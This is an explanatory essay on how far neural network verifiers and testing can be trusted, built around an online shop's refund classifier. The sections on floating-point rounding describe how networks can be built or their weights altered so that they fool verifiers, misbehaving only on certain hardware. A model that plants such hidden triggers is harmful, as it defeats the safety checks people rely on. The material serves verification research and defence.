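The online shop's permission checker follows rules that people wrote, but some decisions depend on patterns that nobody can write down as rules. Suppose the shop offers refunds only for damaged goods, and uses a small neural network to classify the goods in customers' photos as damaged or undamaged. The network calculates its answer from the photo's pixel values and many numbers called weights, which are set during training. A *neural network verifier* is a program that can prove facts about this calculation, but most of these proofs describe an idealized version of it, and verifiers also have faults. Researchers test for both problems, mainly by looking for inputs that contradict a proof and by giving verifiers networks that are known to fail.

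### What a verifier proves

The usual property is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. For a photo *x* and a distance ε, the statement is:

for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε, class(*x*′) = class(*x*).

Distance often means the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255 an attacker may change each one by up to 8. The network gives every class a score and picks the highest, so the verifier must show that the *margin*, the winning score minus the next highest, stays positive for every permitted *x*′.

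As a tiny example, let the input *x* range from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

1.5 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU, a standard building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. Each ReLU term is between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove anything. The verifier therefore splits the range at 0. In each half one of the two terms is 0, so the margin is at least 0.5, and the proof is complete. The best verifiers use this method, called branch and bound. Real networks have thousands of ReLUs, and verifiers often run out of time before they have split the range finely enough.

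For the shop to rely on such a proof, several things must be true:

- The verifier has no fault that lets it accept a false statement.
- The deployed network's arithmetic, including the order of its operations, gives the results that the proof assumes.
- The shop runs the same weights and software that the verifier analysed.
- The permitted inputs include what a real attacker would send.

### A sum that depends on its order

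Most verifiers treat the network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and therefore

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition varies. Graphics processors split a sum among many small units, and software may merge several steps into one for speed. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check others' neural network computations, lists these among the reasons the same network can give different results. It also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out which order a given system uses. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at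 the Software Level*, point out that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine how the calculations will be done. A verifier that receives an ONNX file can't determine which of the two sums the shop's computer will calculate.

The idea of exploiting rounding to defeat a proof dates from 2020 and 2021. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside a verifier's own solver to build networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed. A complete verifier would always reach the right answer if all the arithmetic were exact. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's claims about an already trained network. They also constructed a network that misled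 an incomplete verifier.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding its bounds outwards, but this doesn't account for a deployed network that adds in a different order. Suppose an attacker builds the sum above into the shop's network as a switch, so that 1 leaves the answer alone and 0 swaps "damaged" and "undamaged". A verifier that rounds outwards and uses the second order finds that the switch is exactly 1. This is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but a computer that uses the first order gets 0 and swaps every answer.

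Researchers have since built such networks, which detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results on these networks, including verifiers that safely account for their own rounding errors. An engineer who tests such a network on a different machine from the one it is deployed on would see nothing wrong.

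### Does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much of this danger remains when nobody has tampered with the network. The target was a formally verified certifier, a program that uses a quick check instead of branch and bound. It computes a number *L*, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and certifies a photo if

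margin(*x*) > *L*ε.

For instance, a margin of 2 is enough when *L* is 5 and ε is 0.3, since the margin can fall by at most 1.5. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. It also overestimates how fast the margin can fall, and this overestimate might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding errors.

Murray searched for pairs of inputs that the certifier treated as safe but the running network classified differently, and stopped after finding 30 for each of three image classifiers. These pairs existed only at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the standard values of 0.141 to 0.3. When the same networks ran in a 16-bit format, the distances were thousands of times larger. Companies often convert networks to shorter formats to save time and memory, so converting a network after verifying it can matter.

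At the standard distances, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for the three networks. Murray then altered the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits so that the last hidden layer added one million to each of its values and the output layer subtracted the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But near one million, 32-bit numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases the small differences that determine the answer.

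The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

An accuracy test would not have exposed the altered weights. Comparing the network's 32-bit scores with scores computed at higher precision probably would have, because the change made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The shop could run this comparison on its own photos and hardware, and check that the largest difference is far smaller than the margins. Passing this check is good evidence for a network the shop trained itself, but if the weights came from an untrusted supplier, the largest error might occur on photos the shop didn't try.

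Murray's repair calculates a limit on the rounding error over the whole permitted region and requires the margin to exceed *L*ε plus that limit. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, and on most of the networks it rejected few valid ones. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier itself is a separate, unverified Python program.

Another option is to verify the network's actual code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs with known correct answers. One program computes SoftSign, *x*/(|*x*| + 1), which never decreases as *x* grows if the arithmetic is exact. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at *x* = 15 to about 0.93749994 at *x* = 15.00000286. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs, wrong answers for 3%, and no answer for the rest. The tools couldn't reliably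 check more than one layer of a network at a time.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Faults in these verifiers, like those in solvers, are hard to find when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers (image classifiers whose architecture is related to that of language models). No other tool found a counterexample. The organizers later found that Marabou's proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

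Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks to fail in known places. This resembles the negative testing of specifications, with the fault now in the network and the verifier under test. They made each network as follows:

1. Generate random inputs and, for half of them, choose a secret nearby point that the network should get wrong.
2. Train the network to give the wrong answer at the secret points, but only by a small margin, so that they are hard to find.
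3. During the same training, attack the network repeatedly and teach it to answer correctly wherever the attacks succeed.
4. Attack the finished network much harder, and discard any secret point whose surroundings yield a counterexample.

The third step matters because verifiers usually try a quick attack to find counterexamples before they attempt a proof. If that attack succeeded, the part of the verifier that produces proofs would not be tested. The fourth step left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases has a fault.

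Three well-known verifiers "proved" false statements when tested. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 19 of 20 false statements about vision transformers, which confirms the competition's experience, and for all ten about one other network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly certified networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both rely on a library that worked correctly only if the window moved by its own width each time. When it moved by a different amount, the library calculated wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers used the test cases to help fix the fault.

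The test networks are tiny, with inputs of at most 75 numbers, because verifiers time out on larger ones and a timeout reveals no fault. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence about large networks or unusual layers. No verifier gave a false result on the plain convolutional networks in the collection, and a test set without average pooling would have missed the library's fault.

### How the competition treats wrong answers

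VNN-COMP now includes problems of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample. Another set consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

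When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. In 2026 they stopped accepting inputs slightly outside the permitted region. They still allow the network's output to miss the required value by up to 0.0001 because of rounding. If a counterexample relies on this allowance, the tool that supplied it gets its points, but the organizers don't penalize tools that reported a proof.

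In the main track, the organizers counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool, Agate, gave 955 of them, and its developer partly blames a last-minute bug in how it wrote counterexamples. Such a bug causes a false alarm rather than a false proof. Of the two highest-scoring tools, α,β-CROWN had one penalty and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

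These rules catch a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and can report "proved" if the samples reveal no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, yet SobolBox got full marks on two sets of problems. On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT also got full marks. Its answers may all be right, but Marabou's false proofs on this set in 2023 looked the same. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

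### What such proofs cover in 2026

The table gives the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN, which won, on five sets of problems.

| Network's task | Weights and other parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classify small photos with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
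| Recognize traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel, whereas those for the much smaller vision transformers let every colour value change by 1/255. The quick check that Murray studied has scaled to networks with billions of parameters, but it too proves only that a classification stays the same.

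Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy. One network trained to be easy to verify correctly classified 57.19% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. For 35.49% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the network's answer would stay correct if pixel values changed by up to 8/255.

The aircraft problems are closer to a real safety requirement. Their networks have only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can describe whole ranges of situations directly. Some other problems in the competition cover every state of a simple controlled machine.

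### Why robustness says little about conduct

No such description exists for the shop's photos. A robustness proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same for all photos close to a given one. If the network wrongly classifies a shadow as a crack, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake on every nearby photo.

A dishonest customer also has no reason to stay within ε. It is easier to send a picture of somebody else's broken teapot, or one made by an image generator. The proof about the original photo remains true but doesn't apply to these pictures. The shop can test the assumption that attackers stay within ε by letting red-teamers try to get undeserved refunds in any way they like, then counting how many of the successful photos were inside a region the proofs covered. If almost none were, more robustness proofs would add little protection.

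The input set is even harder to choose when the inputs are sentences. The competition's sentence classifiers are meant to recognize, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

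A general AI system, such as the shop's agent, writes long answers and takes many actions in a row. Whether it deceives a customer or exceeds its authority depends on what those words and actions mean in context, and nobody has a formula for this that a verifier could check over all possible conversations. A proof that the agent's next word stays the same when its input changes slightly would not show that the word is honest. The proof also wouldn't normally cover an attacker who talks the agent into a forbidden refund, because the attacker's message would differ too much from a harmless one.

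## How much confidence does testing an assumption add?

When a test of an assumption finds no fault, people should doubt the proof's conclusion less, and probability theory helps to work out how much less. The reduction depends mainly on how likely the test was to reveal a fault if there was one, and on which doubts the test did not address.

### Adding up the doubts

If a proof is valid, a violation can happen only when at least one of its assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ is false. Therefore

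P(violation) ≤ P(¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ) ≤ P(¬A₁) + … + P(¬Aₙ).

The sum is never too small, whether or not the assumptions are independent, but it may be too large because it counts a case with two false assumptions twice.

These probabilities are degrees of belief. The online shop's parser either reads every request correctly or it doesn't, and a doubt of 2% is how strongly an engineer suspects that it doesn't. The doubts about the shop's permission checker might be as follows, using invented numbers.

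| Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The rules match what the shop meant | 5% |
| The parser reads requests correctly | 2% |
| The records are accurate | 1% |
| Every call passes through the checker | 1% |
| The proof tool and compiler work correctly | 0.1% |
| The processor works correctly | 0.1% |
| **Sum** | **9.2%** |

If the six assumptions were independent, the chance that at least one is false would be 8.9%, so the sum is only slightly pessimistic here. The sum is much less useful when the doubts are large. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect new attacks, update the safety case and take the system offline, and their confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to 115%, which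 gives no information about the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead multiply the three confidences and get about 22%. They consider this exact because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method because the result is very pessimistic for large arguments. Adding doubts is still a safe starting point for a short list of assumptions that must all hold for a proof to apply.

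Suppose an engineer's doubt about an assumption is *q*, and a test would reveal the problem with probability *d* if the assumption were false. If the test never raises a false alarm, then after a pass the doubt is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

A test with a 90% chance of exposing a faulty parser reduces the 2% doubt about the parser to 0.2%, and the total doubt from 9.2% to 7.4%. A test with a 10% chance reduces the doubt about the parser only to 1.8%. Even a perfect test of the parser would leave a total of 7.2%, because the other five doubts remain.

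The list may also omit an assumption. The bound then needs an extra term:

P(violation) ≤ P(¬A₁) + … + P(¬Aₙ) + P(violation although A₁, …, Aₙ are all true).

Testing the listed assumptions does not reduce the last term, the risk from unlisted assumptions. Before the Spectre attacks, for example, testing the listed assumptions would not have reduced the risk from instructions that a processor runs and then undoes. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors assign a number to a missing part of an argument, but that number is a judgement. Realistic tests of the whole system can reduce this risk because they also exercise assumptions that nobody wrote down.

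### What a run without failures shows

Some assumptions fail only on certain requests. A parser might misread one date format and nothing else, so it makes sense to ask how often it fails. Let *p* be the chance of failure on a random request. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Testers therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one in 1,000. (Strictly, the 95% describes how often the method is right. An assessor who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would get almost the same figure.)

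For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives the 4,603 failure-free demands in Bloomfield and Littlewood's example. If the system fails once during the tests, they require 6,635 successful demands to support the same claim.

The rule holds only if testers draw the inputs independently of one another from the operational profile, they recognize every failure, and the software does not change afterwards.

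The fuzzing of lean-zip, the verified compression library, did not meet these conditions. With 105.8 million runs, 3/*n* would be about 2.8 in 100 million, but this is not an estimate of how often lean-zip fails in real use. The campaign found two faults and could not detect wrong output, so the figure could at most apply to memory faults in lean-zip's own code. Fuzzers also commonly make new inputs by altering earlier ones, so the runs are not independent.

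Most importantly, fuzzers don't produce the mix of files that people compress. Suppose one real archive in 1,000 has a feature that the fuzzers never generate, and the program fails on all such archives. Its failure rate in use is then one in 1,000, however many fuzzing runs it passes. If the runs were independent and no kind of input were more than *k* times as common in real use as in fuzzing, the bound would be 3*k*/*n*. But testers rarely know *k*, and it is infinite if users produce some kind of input that the fuzzer never does.

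Fuzzing is still useful because it tries strange inputs that ordinary use seldom includes. This matters most against attackers. The failure rate in ordinary use is almost irrelevant to them, because an attacker who finds one request that the parser misreads can send it every time.

Amazon's comparison of its two authorization engines came closer to meeting the conditions, because it used real traffic. For 10¹⁵ requests without a disagreement, the formula gives three in 10¹⁵. But many requests were presumably alike, and customers keep writing new policies, so this figure is also too optimistic.

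### Very low failure rates

For some systems, even perfectly realistic tests would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight control, that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during ten hours of operation. Such a system fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. To show by the 3/*n* rule that the system is this reliable, they would need about three times as much running time without a failure.

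Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the failures seen during debugging to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

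Software that receives few inputs is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs only 16 days of testing. If each test of the shop's checker took a millisecond, one computer could run three billion tests in 35 days, enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion requests. However, the shop doesn't have that many independent, realistic requests, and its staff could not judge that many decisions. Butler and Finelli note that determining whether an answer is correct often takes longer than computing it.

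Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that developers usually don't rigorously demonstrate that software in the most critical roles is dependable enough. The problem persists, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, takes it as fact that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and asks what regulators, insurers and users should make of this.

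### A test leg beside a proof leg

Since neither proof nor testing is enough alone, a safety case may use both as separate legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much this helps, using a claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Let

- *s* be the probability that the specification is wrong,
- *t* be the probability that an assumption behind the tests is wrong, such as how well they represent real use, and
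- *a* be the doubt that the tests would leave if their assumptions were certainly true.

They cautiously suppose that a leg with a false assumption gives no support. The doubt about the claim is then at most

- *s* with the proof alone,
- *t* + *a*(1 − *t*) with the tests alone, and
- *s*[*t* + *a*(1 − *t*)] with both, if the two legs' assumptions are independent.

If all three values are 10%, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 10%, the tests alone leave 19%, and together they leave 1.9%.

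Running more tests reduces *a* but not *t*. When both are 1%, the tests alone leave about 2% doubt, and more tests cannot bring it below 1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think it unreasonable to assume that the legs are independent. If engineers learned that their tests misrepresented real use, they would suspect that they didn't understand the system well in general, and so would also doubt the specification more.

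### One misreading in both legs

Suppose the person who wrote the formal rules misread the shop's refund limit of 500 dollars per customer as a limit per request, and the proof succeeds for the wrong rule. Staff then judge 4,603 simulated sessions, some of which include several refunds of 499 dollars. If the staff share the misreading, they will mark those sessions as correct.

Suppose that before any tests, the chance of such a mistake in the rules is 10%, and that the 4,603 sessions leave a doubt of 1% when the staff judge them correctly. Let *r* be the probability that the staff judge by the same mistake, given that the rules contain one. For simplicity, suppose nothing else can go wrong with the tests. The doubt with both legs is then

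0.1 × [*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)].

| Chance that the staff share the mistake (*r*) | Doubt with both legs | Reduction from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09% | About 9 times |
| 30% | 3.07% | About 3 times |
| 80% | 8.02% | About 1.2 times |
| 100% | 10% | None |

If the staff have a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not the rules are wrong, the legs are independent and the tests reduce the doubt by a factor of about nine. If the staff learned the policy from the person who wrote the rules, an *r* of 80% may be more realistic, and most of the gain disappears. Even a hundred times as many sessions would leave a doubt of 8%. The shop would do better to have the sessions judged by people who never saw the formal rules and who know the policy from another source, such as past disputes. If this lowered *r* to 30%, the same 4,603 sessions would reduce the doubt to about 3%.

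Littlewood and Wright found a similar effect in a more detailed model. In it, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the system had passed both verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt was 0.022% if a wrong specification never came with a wrong oracle, and 9.8% if it always did. With values they chose to be somewhat more favourable, verification alone and testing alone each left a doubt of about 12%, and the two together left 4.5%.

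Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how to improve the tests. In their model, an incorrect system had a 33% chance of passing, mainly because the oracle was often wrong. That chance fell to 13% when the specification passed an assessment of whether it was clear enough to derive good tests from. They say they made up the probabilities, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

### How good news can lower confidence

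Littlewood and Wright also found that adding a successful proof to successful tests can reduce confidence. The table shows one example, again for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each kind of evidence raises confidence on its own, but adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to more than 3%.

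A successful proof can mean that the system is free of faults, or that the specification is wrong in a way that lets faulty systems pass. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. Almost only perfect systems pass against a correct one, and the imaginary assessor in this example thinks that only about 1% of systems are perfect. A successful proof is therefore roughly a hundred times as likely when the specification is wrong, so it raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the assessor also stops trusting the tests.

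Test results can have the same effect even when no proof is involved. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a clean record made the assessor suspect that the oracle was missing failures.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of their numbers look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this effect. The effect also depends on the claim. If the claim is that the system never fails, passing tests cannot lower confidence in it, since a perfect system is certain to pass. Still, the reasoning is sensible. If engineers expected their checker to contain faults and the proof succeeded on the first attempt, they would have good reason to reread the specification.

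### A second channel that may be perfect

Much stronger claims are possible when a system has two separate ways of staying safe. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody expected to be free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

If each of two such channels fails once in 1,000 demands, it is tempting to conclude that both fail together once in a million. Experiments have shown that this is wrong, because some demands are difficult for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is justified. Their channel A is ordinary software that fails on a random demand with probability *p*A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never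 fail in a way that matters for safety, and *p*B is the probability that it is *not* perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, because one working channel is enough.
2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The system then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about B and doesn't depend on the current demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the chance that A fails on this demand.

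It follows that

P(both channels fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

This requires that either channel alone can keep the system safe, and that the channels share very little machinery. It also treats *p*A and *p*B as known. In practice assessors have to estimate both, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes that could defeat both channels:

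P(both channels fail) ≤ *C* + *p*A × *p*B.

They consider one in 100,000 a plausible value for *C*, one in 1,000 for *p*A and one in 100 for *p*B. The total is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from *C*.

A proof can help to show that B is perfect, but as Littlewood and Rushby explain, a valid proof does not guarantee perfection. The proof shows only that B meets its specification, which may be flawed. Any doubt about the proof's assumptions that bears on B's safety therefore belongs in *p*B.

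For the same reason, the result does not carry over directly to tests of those assumptions. Suppose the shop's engineers put *p*B at 1% for their checker, parser included, and then run 3,000 realistic tests of the parser without a failure. The tests only give them a reason to lower *p*B. They cannot multiply 1% by the parser's bound of one in 1,000 and claim that forbidden refunds happen at most once in 100,000 requests. The parser is part of the checker, and the tests ended before the shop switched its agent on, so if the parser misreads a real request, no second channel will stop the refund.

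Littlewood and Rushby also mention that, for a single channel, it is valid to multiply the probability that the channel is imperfect by its failure rate *if it is imperfect*. To do this, the engineers would have to estimate how often the checker fails if some assumption is false. Tests of the parser don't provide that estimate if the false assumption is about the refund rules.

The shop could instead add a real second channel, such as a limit on refunds to each customer that the payment service enforces using code and records it doesn't share with the checker. If that limit fails to stop one forbidden refund in 1,000, and *p*B is 1%, then *p*A × *p*B is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that both teams misunderstood the same refund policy, *C* is 1%, which is a thousand times larger than the product.

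## How should testing effort be divided among assumptions?

Suppose the online shop has ten weeks to test the assumptions behind its permission checker. It has reason to start with its request parser, because most known faults in verified systems were in interface code. But each further week of testing the parser would probably reveal fewer faults than the week before, and at some point the shop would do better to test another assumption.

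Search theory addresses this kind of choice. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory to a US Navy group that looked for better ways to find enemy submarines during the Second World War. A searcher has limited time, a guess about how likely the object is to be in each place, and a sensor that may miss it. Someone looking for a false assumption is in much the same position, except that several assumptions can be false at once. The method proposed below adapts the theory to the assumptions of a proof, but it is not established practice.

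### A procedure adapted from search theory

1. List the assumptions of the proof.
2. For each one, estimate the chance that it is false and the harm that would follow, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiply the two to get its *risk weight*, *w*.
3. Estimate how quickly testing would expose the fault if there were one. This is the *detection rate*, *k*.
4. Spend the next hour where it removes the most risk.
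5. Update the estimates with the results, and repeat.

The simplest model supposes that every week of testing has the same chance of exposing a fault that earlier weeks missed. If the engineers repair whatever they find, the risk they can expect to have left after *t* weeks is

*w* exp(−*kt*),

where exp(*x*) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. More testing then removes risk at a rate of *wk* exp(−*kt*) per week. Search theorists call this the rate of return. As *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains, the best plan starts where the return is highest and brings in other places as the return falls to their level.

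Step 5 can go badly wrong if a test could not have found the fault. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic. Ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing, so the search moved elsewhere. The wreck was in the area they had covered, but the crash had apparently silenced both beacons. A year later, French investigators asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for help. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their work. After a failed search, the analysts reduced the probability of each searched place according to how likely the search was to have found the wreck there. They put that chance at 77% for the beacon search. They also capped each sensor's detection probability at 90%, because experience had shown such estimates to be optimistic. Since they doubted that the beacons had worked, they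 drew a second probability map that ignored the beacon search, and the wreck was in a high-probability area of that map. Searchers found it in 2011 after one week. In a discussion of the paper, Welsh (2014) points out that they would not have found it if they had treated the area as already searched.

Unlike the searchers, testers can check their tests before becoming more confident in the parser, by planting a fault in it and seeing whether the tests find it.

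### Dividing ten weeks among four assumptions

The numbers in this example are invented, and it leaves out the refund rules to keep the arithmetic short.

| Assumption | Risk weight *w* | Detection rate *k* per week | Chance that one week exposes a fault | Risk removed per week at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary shim | 0.20 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.100 |
| Environment model | 0.10 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.020 |
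| Hardware | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Proof checker | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.002 |

The shop begins with the shim, where testing removes risk five times as fast as anywhere else. After 3.2 weeks the return there has fallen to 0.02 per week, the same as for the environment model. From then on the shop tests both and keeps their returns equal. If the shim gets *t* of the ten weeks, this means

0.1 exp(−0.5*t*) = 0.02 exp(−0.2(10 − *t*)),

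so *t* is about 5.2 and the environment model gets the other 4.8 weeks. The return is then 0.0076 per week, still well above what the shop could get from hardware or the proof checker. Hardware would get its first hour only if the shop had almost 18 weeks.

| Plan | Shim | Environment model | Hardware | Proof checker | Total risk left | Largest single risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
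| Equal split | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.061 |
| Smallest total | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.050 |
| Smallest maximum | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.044 |

More than half of the remaining 0.12 comes from the two untested assumptions. The plan excludes them because ten weeks of testing would barely reduce their contribution, not because they are safe.

### When an attacker picks the weakest point

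The last row of the table covers the case where an attacker can prepare only one kind of attack and picks the assumption with the largest remaining risk. The shop then wants to make the largest risk as small as possible.

Reducing the shim's risk to 0.05 takes 2.8 weeks, and reducing the environment model's risk to the same level takes 3.5 weeks. The hardware risk is already 0.05, so from that point an attacker would do equally well targeting any of the three, and the shop has to reduce all three risks together. About three-quarters of the remaining time goes to hardware because its faults are so slow to find. The proof checker still gets no time because its risk of 0.02 never becomes the largest.

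Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar shift in a model of defending sites where damage falls linearly with effort rather than exponentially. The best policy against chance events concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads it to protect the most vulnerable sites.

In the shop's case, the shift lowers the largest risk only from 0.050 to 0.044, while raising the total from 0.12 to 0.15. Many attackers can also try one weakness after another with almost no effort, and they succeed if any assumption is false in a way they can exploit. The shop should therefore go back to minimizing the total, but still raise the weights to allow for deliberate attacks.

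### How much the guesses matter

The plan with the smallest total remaining risk depends only slightly on the weights. If the shop guessed twice the shim's true weight, the best plan moves one week from the shim to the environment model, and keeping the old plan adds 0.002 to the remaining risk. Hardware would get some time only if its weight were about three times as large. Detection rates matter somewhat more. The shim should get 6.5 weeks if its rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and 3.6 weeks if its rate is 1.

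The plan against an attacker is much more sensitive to the weight guessed for hardware. Halving that weight leaves hardware no testing time, while doubling it gives hardware 6.4 of the ten weeks. An engineer who can't say whether the hardware risk is 0.025 or 0.1 therefore can't get useful advice from this version of the model.

Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development*, used the same exponential model to divide 50,000 working hours among ten software modules. When they raised the estimated number of faults in one module by 40%, its share of the hours grew by 12%. They assumed that a project would have failure data for each module, but for most assumptions behind a proof, an engineer would have only a judgement.

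A plan can be robust even when its estimate of risk is badly wrong. If the hardware weight is really 0.25, ignoring hardware is a small mistake because testing it would have helped little, but the shop believes its total risk is 0.12 when it is 0.32. The model is therefore more trustworthy for choosing the next test than as evidence that the system is safe.

Hong points out that any "optimal" search plan is optimal only for the searcher's guesses, and another plan may do better for the object's actual location. When two analysts disagree, the usual method is to average their estimates and make one plan. Hong gives examples in which making a plan for each analyst and averaging the plans works better. Nobody can know in advance which method will be better, because that depends on where the object is.

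### Testing or extending the proof?

The shop would do better to spend its ten weeks on measures other than testing if they reduce the same risks faster. In this model, testing takes ln(10)/*k*, or about 2.3/*k*, weeks to cut a risk to a tenth, which is 4.6 weeks for the shim, 11.5 for the environment model, 23 for the proof checker and 46 for hardware.

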